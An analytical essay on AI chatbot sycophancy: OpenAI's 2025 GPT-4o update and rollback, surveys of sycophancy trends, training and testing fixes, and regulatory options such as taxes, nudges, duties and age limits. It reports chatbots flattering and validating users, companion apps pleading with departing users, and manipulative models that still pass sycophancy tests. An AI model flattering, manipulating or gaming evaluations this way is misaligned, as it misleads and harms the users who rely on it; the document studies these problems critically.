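In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By the time of the update, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company. Engineers made many candidate versions, and OpenAI gave some of its users the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users responded most favourably to the version staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

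OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update passed OpenAI's tests of ability, safety and general behaviour. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, its written principles for how models should behave, discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the updated model too prone to validating users and prolonging conversations. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it.

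The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

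That version, from March, was flattering too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, but going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from cases that reporters find how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

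In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less. Willison noted at the time that the older models disappeared from people's accounts without a transition period. Many users protested. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". Some users cancelled their subscriptions, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025).

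Within days, Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers. By 12 August every paying user could select it again, and VentureBeat reported that he had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again. During a live podcast with Altman, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February as planned, but outside developers could still build products with it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

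### What GPT-4o's users wanted

Users in the A/B test preferred the April update, while the most vocal members of the public hated it. Both reactions may have been genuine. People can enjoy compliments at first and tire of them after many replies, and an average across all users can hide a minority who strongly object.

The August protest is evidence that some people strongly wanted GPT-4o, but not that they wanted sycophancy. OpenAI says they valued its conversational style and warmth, and needed time to move creative work to another model. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. Some of the anger may have come from losing something familiar, much as students valued a mug more once they owned it.

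The figure of 0.1 per cent understates this demand, because OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who could choose it. OpenAI had also used feedback from GPT-4o's users to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some people may have left GPT-4o because its replacements had become more like it.

Someone who subscribed at $20 a month just to keep GPT-4o showed that its decision value to them was at least $20 a month. The payment doesn't measure its true value, which could have been higher for a novelist than for someone who had stopped seeing friends.

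### Whether chatbots are becoming more sycophantic

Two surveys of about 100 models each seem to disagree about the trend.

| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102, from 17 companies | 100 |
| Period | Up to September 2026 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Questions | 60 opening messages about 30 decisions | 100 test prompts |
| Measure | Share of arguments that support the user's leaning | Relationship-seeking behaviour, scored from 1 to 10 |
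| Yearly change | −0.24 percentage points since 2024 (not significant) | +0.95 points |

Conlon and Schwardmann found that every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. Their figures imply that a rise of more than about 1.3 percentage points a year is unlikely. Kirk and colleagues found a larger increase, of nearly two points on a ten-point scale over two years.

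Both results can be right because the surveys measured different behaviours. A chatbot can claim to have missed the user and still list as many arguments against the user's plan as it did a year ago. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) made models engage more warmly with the user's point of view without making them defer more on the substance.

The two behaviours can increase together. The steering vector that made Kirk and colleagues' model friendlier also made it much more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured flattery and agreement, and found no significant trend in either. The studies' different dates may explain part of their disagreement, since Kirk and colleagues' survey begins in 2023 and gives more weight to the years when chattier models replaced the early, fairly impersonal ones.

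The questions differed too. A chatbot has little chance to present itself as a friend when someone asks about a tax bill, so Conlon and Schwardmann's survey could miss a change that is obvious in conversations about loneliness.

Neither average describes what a typical user experiences, because both give a model with a few thousand users the same weight as one with hundreds of millions. The surveys also tested models without any history of conversations with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points. So as more products remember their users, people could encounter more sycophancy even if the underlying models stay the same.

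### Whether competition corrects the problem

Competition doesn't seem to be driving companies towards ever more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann used an instruction to make their chatbot more sycophantic than all 102 models. Companies could easily do the same, but the study's participants slightly disliked the result. People preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, so a company can win users by improving other qualities.

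Reversing an increase is harder than stopping one, however. In the earlier example, a flattering assistant was worth $8 less to the user than a candid one, but a bias of $9 made it seem worth $1 more. If only one company makes its assistant candid, it has to charge at least $1 less to keep this user from leaving for a flattering rival. If it keeps its price at $20 a month and 5 per cent of its million subscribers leave, it loses $1 million a month in revenue. If all companies made their assistants candid at once, the user would have no flattering rival to choose and would be $8 better off.

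Something like this happened at OpenAI after it released GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman said that the company had reduced the serious mental health risks and so could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again.

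If a supplier withdraws, another may also take its place. OpenAI and the companion app Replika stopped working together after some OpenAI staff worried about users' dependence on the app. Replika was still operating in 2025, when De Freitas and colleagues found that it was one of five apps using emotional pressure on departing users.

If the user in the example learned enough to reduce the bias below $8, they would choose the candid assistant at the same price. Competition should therefore work best where people soon see the results of advice, as when a program fails to run. It works less well for a business plan that takes two years to fail.

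Reputation has a similar limit, because people can only ridicule flattery they notice. Public ridicule helped to end the April update within days, but most of the students who debugged programs with an agreeable chatbot didn't notice that it was agreeable, so they couldn't complain about it.

Employers should be more likely than consumers to choose a candid chatbot, because they get no pleasure from a chatbot flattering their staff and can test it on their own work before buying. But their demand may not change what consumers get. A company could instruct its business chatbot to put accuracy first, using an instruction like the one Naveed and Fain tested, and leave its consumer chatbot as agreeable as before.

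How a company earns money also affects how much it gains from long conversations. A company that sells advertising can earn more when users stay longer, because it can show them more adverts. A subscriber pays the same $20 whether they chat for one hour or sixty, and the company pays for the computing power used in every extra reply. A subscription business therefore has less reason to prolong conversations.

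A company that charges for a chatbot still needs people to renew, and they decide by how much they want it at the time (its decision value). Someone who keeps wanting a companion after enjoying it less may pay for years. The users who objected most strongly to losing GPT-4o included many subscribers, so charging for a chatbot doesn't remove the incentive to make people attached to it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much money sycophancy makes. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former US consumer protection officials, lists questions that companies should answer. One is whether they have compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions affect retention and paid subscriptions. Another is whether the executives responsible for safety earn more when user numbers grow. A company that found it would lose few users through candour would have little excuse for delay, but one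 that found it would lose many would be unlikely to reform alone.

### Changing what training rewards

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding undeserved agreement. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would prevent training from increasing it. In the example where training raised endorsement of a mistake from 20 to 56 per cent, the company would subtract 0.405 from the reward each time the model endorsed the mistake. This would cancel the raters' bias, so the rate would stay at its original 20 per cent.

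Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this penalty. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several replies. But the penalty depends on a reliable way to detect when a model agrees with a mistake. This is feasible when the question is about the capital of France but much harder when it is about a quarrel, and a model under strong training may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

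A company can also instruct its reward model to favour particular qualities, such as truthfulness. In a 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues had a reward model score replies as if the user had explicitly asked for the truth. Choosing the highest-scoring replies this way gave more truthful answers than choosing them with the ordinary reward model.

Companies could also change the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and checking which kinds of claim raters reward a model for agreeing with. A company could then give less weight to ratings that favoured a reply for agreeing with a user who was wrong. Meta already does something similar for superficial features, by discarding pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed existing ratings but didn't train a model on corrected ones, so the size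 of the benefit is unknown.

Shapira and colleagues see their findings as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or AI judges. But AI judges can also be biased. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness, the guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

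Researchers trained a small model with 20 scoring guides favouring values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and with 20 others favouring the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the first set and 36.9 per cent with the second. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. A company can avoid the problem by reading its scoring guides and testing what they reward.

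Filtering the training data is less dependable. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove problematic conversations, which reduced the harmful behaviour in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced the harm only a little, yet improved the model's scores on safety tests.

Companies also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, and it accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. This is close to making true value the goal instead of decision value. But OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April update came out, so a written principle helps only if it affects training and release decisions.

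### Collecting ratings later

After the April update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for well-being, says short-term evaluations teach models to confuse emotional support with endorsement.

Users' later answers have to carry enough weight to change which reply scores higher. Suppose 80 per cent of users give flattering advice a thumbs-up and 60 per cent give one to candid advice. Three months later, 30 per cent of those who got flattery say the advice served them well, against 55 per cent of those who got candour. If the later answers have a weight of *w* and the instant ratings have a weight of 1 − *w*, flattery scores 80 − 50*w* and candour scores 60 − 5*w*. Candour scores higher only when *w* is above about 44 per cent.

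Later ratings are harder to collect because people who lost money may have left, and those who stayed may not remember which reply persuaded them. Retention is a poor substitute, since HH did well on daily return, but companies may be tempted to use it because they already record it. A better method would be to ask a random sample of users, including those who have left, about specific advice after its results are known. No developer appears to have published a comparison of models trained on instant and delayed ratings.

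### Testing before release

OpenAI responded to the April failure by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if the A/B results were good. The promise matters more than the tests, because they can't protect users if the company overrules them whenever a version is popular.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's later changes helped. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and an MIT laboratory found it significantly better in simulated crises. But GPT-5 still responded poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots, and it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. It was also little better in ordinary quarrels, where Cheng and colleagues found that both models readily took the user's side.

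Having a test doesn't guarantee a candid model either. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test by 2022, but Vennemeyer and colleagues still found excessive praise in some replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests, and sometimes better.

A good release test should therefore resemble the way people use the product, including long conversations and users who don't want to hear disagreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from such users, compared with 14 per cent from users who were open to correction. The test should also include memory, because its effect varies between models. Adding a user's profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 percentage points in GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus.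 The company should report results for vulnerable users separately, because harm to them could be missed in the overall results.

### Defaults, settings and break reminders

ChatGPT now lets users choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly", and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. These settings help people who know what they want. The default matters more for people who don't suspect flattery, like the woman with the weak plan for a shop, because the settings do little for them.

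A model can be candid by default without being cold. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, participants compared replies with equivalent substance. They preferred the more receptive ones and were more willing to seek advice from whoever had written them. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company can check for this by asking a model the same questions under every personality setting, to confirm that its tone changes but its judgements, such as its verdict on a business plan, stay the same.

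Companies can also limit what a chatbot remembers when someone asks for facts or a judgement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the effect of a user's profile fell from 7.0 to 3.9 percentage points when a long, unrelated conversation separated the profile from the question. They suggest leaving the profile out when the user may need correcting. This would make the chatbot somewhat less convenient, because one that forgets a user's allergies gives worse advice about dinner.

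Break reminders are the weakest of these measures on present evidence. ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no measured effect. Time limits have worked on social media, but this is little reason to expect reminders to work, because people chose those limits in advance. A reminder arrives when the person most wants to continue, and takes one click to dismiss. OpenAI could test reminders by showing them to a random half of willing users, recording both groups' total time with the chatbot over several months, and asking whether they were happy with how they had spent that time.

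If a companion app pleads with departing users, the company can start with a simpler change and have the app say a polite goodbye that requires nothing from the user. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people would then leave much sooner.

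## Choosing a remedy that fits

A company that stops flattering its users, or lets them leave easily, may lose some of them to a rival. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, argues that regulation can solve this problem by holding every competitor to the same minimum standard. The government must then choose the right kind of regulation, and lawmakers developed the most familiar kinds to deal with other failures.

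### Why the usual cures fall short

Disclosure addresses hidden quality by telling buyers a fact they lack, and certification does so by having an independent tester vouch for that fact. Liability to third parties addresses externalities, because a company that must compensate outsiders has a reason to stop harming them. None of these remedies changes the choice of a user who already sees the behaviour and wants it.

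Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, favour notices telling users that they are talking to a machine, since these cost little and may help some users. But Fraser and colleagues also point out that people can feel strongly about a chatbot while knowing that it isn't human. Some deliberately let themselves treat it as human because they find the conversation richer that way.

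The usual remedies are more useful when several failures occur together. In the earlier example of 100 owners with weak shop plans, flattery caused 30 extra leases, and a plain statement about the assistant's praise prevented 15 of them. That statement is worth requiring even though it didn't prevent the other 15. Certification could help before anyone starts a conversation. A tester could give every chatbot the same good and bad plans and publish how well each one tells them apart. Employers would probably use the scores to buy a candid assistant, though some consumers might use them to find the most flattering one.

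Liability to outsiders can protect users by accident. If the company had to repay suppliers the $2,000 they lose when a shop fails, it would have some reason to make its chatbot flatter users less, and fewer owners would sign leases. But the owner loses $30,000, so the company would pay only about 6 per cent of the $32,000 total loss, which may be too little to change how it trains the chatbot.

Fraser and colleagues describe the harms of companion chatbots as externalities, because companies keep the profits while the harms fall on users, families and public institutions. The term fits families and public institutions, but users chose to use the product. Many of them will defend it, so a remedy that depends on users complaining or suing will miss much of the harm.

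### Principles for taxes, bans and nudges

Allcott and Sunstein prefer taxes and subsidies to bans for regulating internalities, because a ban also stops people who have good reasons for their choice. In experiments, some shoppers still strongly preferred traditional light bulbs after seeing clear information about their energy costs. A ban would harm these shoppers, while a moderate tax could help those who had overlooked the costs.

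The tax should equal the average bias of the people on the margin, meaning those who would change their choice if the price changed slightly. People who would buy at almost any price don't count towards the average, since the tax doesn't change what they do. Economists set pollution taxes the same way, using harm to others in place of bias.

The second principle is to target the people making the mistake, as clear information and self-binding contracts do. But a remedy can reach the wrong people. Allcott and Sunstein cite an argument that many subsidies for efficient products go to keen environmentalists, who hear about them first and need them least. Time limits for a companion app could similarly attract people who already control their use.

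Third, a policy should depend as little as possible on things regulators can't know. American fuel-economy standards for 2012 to 2016 needed 2,142 pages of supporting documents, much of them about which technologies carmakers would adopt. Regulators would have to guess even more to set the right amount of warmth for every conversation, but very little to require that every user be able to choose a candid version.

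The last principle is to adopt the policy with the largest net benefit. This requires an estimate of the bias, because without one a government can't tell whether a tax is too high or too low.

### A hundred users of a $10 app

The best remedy depends on who the users are. In an invented example, a companion app costs $10 a month, and 100 subscribers all think it is worth $14. For 60 of them it is, so each gains $4. The other 40 get only $5 of value, so each loses $5. In the second column of results, 40 subscribers gain and 60 lose.

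| Policy | 60 unbiased, 40 biased | 40 unbiased, 60 biased |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 × 4 − 40 × 5 = +$40 | 40 × 4 − 60 × 5 = −$140 |
| Ban | $0 | $0 |
| Tax below $4 | +$40 | −$140 |
| Tax above $4 | $0 | $0 |
| Self-set limit that frees half of the biased users | 60 × 4 − 20 × 5 = +$140 | 40 × 4 − 30 × 5 = +$10 |

A tax below $4 changes nobody's choice. It moves money from users to the government, which leaves the total unchanged if the government spends it equally well. A tax above $4 makes everyone cancel, so it has the same effect as a ban. No tax can separate the two groups, because both are willing to pay the same amount for the app.

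Allcott and Sunstein's rule, which sets the tax equal to the average bias, still gives the best available tax. If 40 of the 100 users are biased, the tax is 0.4 × $9 = $3.60. That is too low to make anyone cancel, and the app does more good than harm. If 60 are biased, the app does more harm than good, and the tax of $5.40 makes everyone cancel. A ban becomes better than doing nothing once 45 users are biased.

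The self-set limit does best in both columns because it frees some biased users and leaves the others alone. But it beats a ban only if enough biased users take it up. It would have to free more than 28 of them if there are 60, and more than 82 if there are 90. Limits are therefore better for a product that many people use happily, and a ban is better for one that harms nearly all its users. Limits also fail if the biased users don't know that they overrate the app.

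### When people can use a little less

Taxes work better when people can cut down on something without giving it up. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Optimal Taxes for Sin Goods*, show that a tax on each unit of a tempting good, such as potato chips, brings large gains to people with self-control problems and small losses to everyone else.

The companion priced by the hour in the earlier example shows why. Each $1 an hour of price or bias changes a user's time with it by 15 hours a month. Half of the users have no bias and use it for 45 hours a month. The rest have a bias of $2 an hour and use it for 75 hours, and the 30 excess hours leave them $30 a month worse off. A tax of 10 cents an hour cuts everyone's use by 1.5 hours. An unbiased user loses hours that were barely worth having, a loss of 1.5 × $0.10 ÷ 2 = 7.5 cents. A biased user gives up hours with an average true value of −$1.95, and so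 gains 1.5 × $1.95, or about $2.93.

A tax of $1 an hour, the average bias, makes unbiased users $7.50 a month worse off and biased users $22.50 better off, before counting the tax they pay. Unbiased users now use the companion for 30 hours and pay $30, while biased users use it for 60 hours and pay $60. If the government shares the money equally, everyone gets $45 back and ends up $7.50 better off. O'Donoghue and Rabin also find that such a tax can sometimes help everybody, because people with self-control problems consume more and so pay more of it. A ban would make unbiased users $67.50 a month worse off. Even biased users would lose $37.50, because they get a lot of value from their first 45 hours.

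The best tax rate may be higher than the average bias across users. When biased users respond more strongly to price, they account for more of the hours that the tax prevents, so the average bias weighted by those hours is higher. *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (Haavio and Kotakorpi, 2007) finds that the best tax exceeds the average distortion under mild conditions, but that voting usually sets the tax too low.

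A tax can also fall hardest on people with little money. Lockwood, Allcott and Taubinsky studied this problem for sugary drinks and estimated that existing taxes in cities such as Berkeley were somewhat too low. In their analysis, the best tax is lower if poor people consume most of the drinks, but higher if poor people are more biased or cut back more when the price rises. The best tax on companion apps depends on whether poorer users are more biased than richer ones, which the trials described so far don't measure.

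### When a nudge beats a tax

Nudges, such as reminders, defaults and warning labels, change behaviour without changing prices or removing options. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) concludes that nobody can judge a nudge's effect on welfare without considering its context. Theory can still narrow down what to look for.

Galle (2013), in *Regulation from the Inside Out*, treats a nudge as a kind of price. New York City tried to cap sugary drinks at 16 ounces a cup, but people could still get more by going back for a refill. The bother of the second trip worked like a small charge. Unlike a tax, it raised no money that the government could use to cut other taxes that discourage work.

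But a tax also costs people who weren't making a mistake. Galle shows that a well-aimed nudge is better than a tax when this cost exceeds the benefit of the revenue. In the hourly example, a $1 tax costs unbiased users $7.50 each, or $3.75 averaged over all users, and raises an average of $45 per user. If each dollar of revenue lets the government cut another tax and avoid 5 cents of economic waste, the revenue is worth an extra $2.25, and a nudge that corrected the bias equally well would be better. If each dollar avoids 10 cents of waste, the revenue is worth an extra $4.50, and the tax would be better.

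Few nudges correct a bias as fully as a tax can. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices for cigarettes, alcohol, flu vaccines, household electricity and water. Electricity nudges, mostly reports comparing households with their neighbours, cut consumption by 4.75 per cent on average. A 1 per cent price rise cuts it by 0.45 per cent, so an 11 per cent tax would have had the same effect. Nudges had the same effect as a 28 per cent price rise for cigarettes and a 34 per cent rise for alcohol.

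Nudges changed behaviour more cheaply than taxes or subsidies in all five markets. But a government can keep raising a tax until it has dealt with the problem, while a nudge soon reaches its limit. At full scale, taxes or subsidies therefore did more good than nudges in every market except cigarettes. The best electricity tax was worth about seven times as much as the best nudge. These results assume that nudges correct mistakes, but the ranking was the same when List and colleagues assumed that nudges only partly correct them.

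That assumption matters, because a nudge can change the wrong people's behaviour. *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) examines whether fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks leave shoppers better off. In two online experiments, every label reduced demand for the less fuel-efficient car or the sugary drink. But the drink labels had more effect on people with less bias, and the effect of the car labels was unrelated to bias. Graphic health warnings reduced demand more than plain nutrition facts did, but did less good overall.

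In the companion example, suppose a frightening label makes an hour seem $1 worse to unbiased users and has no effect on biased ones. Average use falls by 7.5 hours a month, but each unbiased user loses $7.50 and nobody gains. With no tax in place, Allcott, Cohen and their colleagues estimated that the drink labels did slightly more good than harm and the car labels slightly more harm than good. With the best tax already correcting the average error, both kinds of label did harm, because they mostly added noise to people's choices. The exact figures are unlikely to hold outside the experiments, but a warning on a companion app could similarly scare off contented users while the most attached ones ignore it.

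Remedies can do much more good when they are better targeted. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, found that home energy reports were beneficial, although traditional evaluations overstated the benefit by a factor of 3.7, and that sending them to better-chosen households would double the benefit. A companion app could offer usage limits first to people who keep deleting and reinstalling it, but it would have to monitor them closely to do so. Governments can also combine taxes with nudges, and Farhi and Gabaix, in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, give a general theory of how to set the two together.

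### Limits, defaults and interruptions

Self-set limits suit people who know they use an AI companion more than they want to. When researchers offered limits to social media users, most set them, and use fell by 16 per cent. Limits place almost no burden on other users, but they do little for people who are harmed by believing flattery.

Users can get around a limit by lifting it or opening a different companion, so a limit is harder to get around if changes take effect the next day and it covers every companion app on the phone. Another option is a charge on late-night use that applies only to users who sign up for it in advance. They would receive a fixed sum equal to what they expect to pay, and the charge would still discourage them from using the app late at night.

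Companies may also respond to a remedy. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models a monopolist whose contract includes an attractive option as bait. Naive customers expect to choose it, but give in to temptation and choose something more profitable for the company. Reminders and commitment prompts help more customers keep to their plans. The company then has to supply the bait to more people, which gives it a reason to change the terms, and exploitation may increase. A companion app might, for instance, make its cheap plan for light users worse. Regulators who promote limits should therefore watch prices and terms as well as hours of use.

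A candid default helps people who don't suspect flattery, which limits fail to do, and anyone who wants encouragement can change the setting. The main loophole is that the chatbot could offer the change when a user is likely to accept it, such as just after it has criticised their story. A rule could stop the chatbot from suggesting the change and delay any switch until the next day. Users should also be able to choose different settings for different purposes.

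Friction makes people pause. A companion might ask for confirmation after midnight or stop for ten minutes every two hours. This may help people who carry on without thinking, but it annoys everyone else. In the 100-user example, suppose friction leads 20 of the 40 biased users to quit, and the annoyance costs each of the 80 people who remain $1 a month. The total is $140 − $80 = $60, compared with $40 under no policy. The gain disappears if the annoyance costs each person $1.25.

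Breaks may even keep people using a product for longer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) cites earlier research in which breaks sustained long-term engagement, and the online gamers who were offered limits played shorter sessions but for more weeks. An AI companion could also exploit a compulsory break by promising the user a surprise afterwards.

### Duties and bans

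A government could impose a general duty on the company instead of listing what a chatbot may not do. Fraser and colleagues propose a duty of care that would require companies providing AI companions to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They argue that a list of forbidden outputs will miss dependence, because it builds up over many private conversations. They also appeal to an old legal principle that those who benefit from other people's reliance owe them something in return.

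A duty of loyalty is narrower. Some proposals that Bernstein reviews would stop companies from putting engagement ahead of users' well-being, and others would bar them from fostering emotional dependence. Either duty could protect users who like the product and would never complain, as long as a regulator can enforce it for them.

These duties require little work from regulators at first, since the company has the chat logs and can run the tests. They can also allow gentler responses than blocking. For example, Fraser and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could change its tone or slow the conversation when a user is becoming dependent.

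A user's best interests are hard to determine. A nervous company might remove warmth from every conversation, depriving people who knowingly enjoy it. The duty would be fairer to adults if it protected what they would choose when well informed and not tempted. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object that they can't tell what an open-ended duty requires. Similar pressure in the UK turned a planned broad duty for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules, and companies that follow the rules are protected from liability. Fraser and colleagues want regulators and industry to write guidance together, but they don't want a completed checklist to prove that a company has met its duty. They leave most of the proposal's details to later work.

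For some behaviours, banning the particular feature is simpler. The usual objection is that some people value what the ban removes. This objection is weak for AI companions that plead with users not to leave, because De Freitas and colleagues found that the pleading kept people chatting without making the chat more enjoyable. It is much stronger for simulated emotion, which many users want and which seems to relieve loneliness for a while.

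Companies can get round a ban on particular words. If a rule forbids "please don't leave", the companion can promise "one more thing" instead, a tactic that also kept people chatting. A better rule would limit how much longer people stay after the companion's farewell than after a plain goodbye, and require companies to test for it.

Bernstein recommends treating such bans as recalls, in which an unsafe product leaves the market until the maker fixes it. Carmakers already carry out some recalls by updating software remotely, and a chatbot company could disable a feature the same way. Bernstein also wants companies to prove before launch that a companion doesn't encourage excessive use or displace human relationships. A company that is refused at first could still be approved later. The US medicines regulator sends more than a third of drug applications back with a list of problems to fix,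 and most applicants who resubmit eventually succeed.

Proving that a companion is safe would be hard, because even a large trial can miss rare but severe harm. Requiring strict proof before launch could therefore keep out companions that do more good than harm, though weaker proof would falsely reassure people. Recalls also hurt some users. Users have grieved when companies abruptly changed their companions, so Fraser and colleagues ask for gradual changes with plenty of notice, but Bernstein argues from the same grief that waiting lets more people become attached and makes later changes more painful.

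Suppliers abroad could ignore any of these rules. Bernstein proposes making Apple and Google remove offending apps from their American stores, and using payment companies as a second check. This would stop most casual users, but not someone who downloads a model and runs it at home.

### Age limits

The case against overruling people's choices is much weaker for children than for adults, so an age limit needs less evidence that the choice is a mistake. An age limit protects children who would otherwise practise friendship mainly on a companion that never disagrees. It also takes a source of comfort from some teenagers and makes adults prove their age. If the limit covered only companion features, teenagers could still use chatbots for help with homework. Fraser and colleagues think the objections to age limits on social media are less serious here, because children could still use chatbots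 with adequate safeguards.

Teenagers can lie about their age or borrow an adult's account. Some proposals let parents give consent, but Bernstein notes that minors routinely get round parental controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. Bernstein accepts that some minors will evade any limit. The aim is to exclude minors by default and to hold a company responsible if it doesn't check ages properly.

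### Taxes on a free product

When a chatbot is free, a government could tax the time users spend on it or the company's advertising. A tax on time has the advantages of the hourly tax above, but users' biases may be very different for an hour of companionship and an hour of help with tax forms. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots reduced people's errors on problems with right answers, so a tax on all use would discourage many conversations that leave people better off. It would also do little about flattery, which can harm users in minutes. A tax on time therefore makes sense only for products that people use mainly for companionship, but companies would respond by adding a calendar or a calculator and calling the product an assistant.

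A tax on advertising revenue changes the company's incentives instead of the user's. Suppose an extra hour of chat brings in 10 cents from adverts and costs 6 cents in computing. A 40 per cent tax on advertising revenue takes 4 cents, so the company no longer profits from prolonging the conversation. A 40 per cent tax on profit would leave the company with 2.4 cents, so it would still gain from every extra hour.

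If the company cut back its free service, much of the harm would fall on users who can't afford a subscription. The company might also replace adverts with commissions on products that the chatbot recommends, which could make its advice worse. The tax wouldn't apply to a subscription app whose users keep paying because they feel attached to it.

### How failure would show

Any of these remedies can fail while its most obvious statistic improves, so whoever introduces one should decide beforehand what else to measure.

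| Remedy | Figure that could look good | Result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-set limits | Many users set one | The heaviest users lift theirs, or spend the time on another companion |
| Candid default | Most users keep it | People switch to flattery just before large decisions |
| Friction and breaks | Sessions get shorter | Total hours stay the same over several months, or only contented users leave |
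| Duty of care or loyalty | Companies publish more risk assessments | Users do no better, or chatbots turn away people who want ordinary comfort |
| Ban on pleading farewells | The forbidden phrases disappear | People still stay much longer than after a plain goodbye |
| Age limit | Fewer accounts belong to declared minors | As many teenagers as before say in anonymous surveys that they use companions |
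| Tax on time | Average hours fall | Light users cut back and the most biased don't |
| Tax on advertising | Companies show fewer adverts | Conversations stay as long, and commissions replace the adverts |

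## What the laws require and how to judge them

American state legislatures considered about 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026). JCOTS is a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology. Some new rules restrict flattery or simulated emotion, while others only require a notice. Five questions help to tell them apart:

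1. Which behaviour does the rule name?
2. Does the rule change that behaviour, or only tell people about it?
3. Whom does it cover?
4. How will anyone measure compliance?
5. What result would show that the rule had failed?

The most common rule requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI. It doesn't restrict flattery, companionship or any other behaviour that users like. It usually covers everyone, and an inspector can check compliance by opening the app. The rule fails if it is meant to stop people from mistaking software for a person and they still do, or if it is meant to make flattery less persuasive and flattery sways them as much as before.

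### Twelve laws on companion chatbots

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that state legislatures had passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

All 12 laws require the AI notice and a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. All except Rhode Island's law and New York's first one, from 2025, also add protections for minors, which generally include blocking sexual content, preventing emotional manipulation, limiting rewards that prolong use, and giving parents controls.

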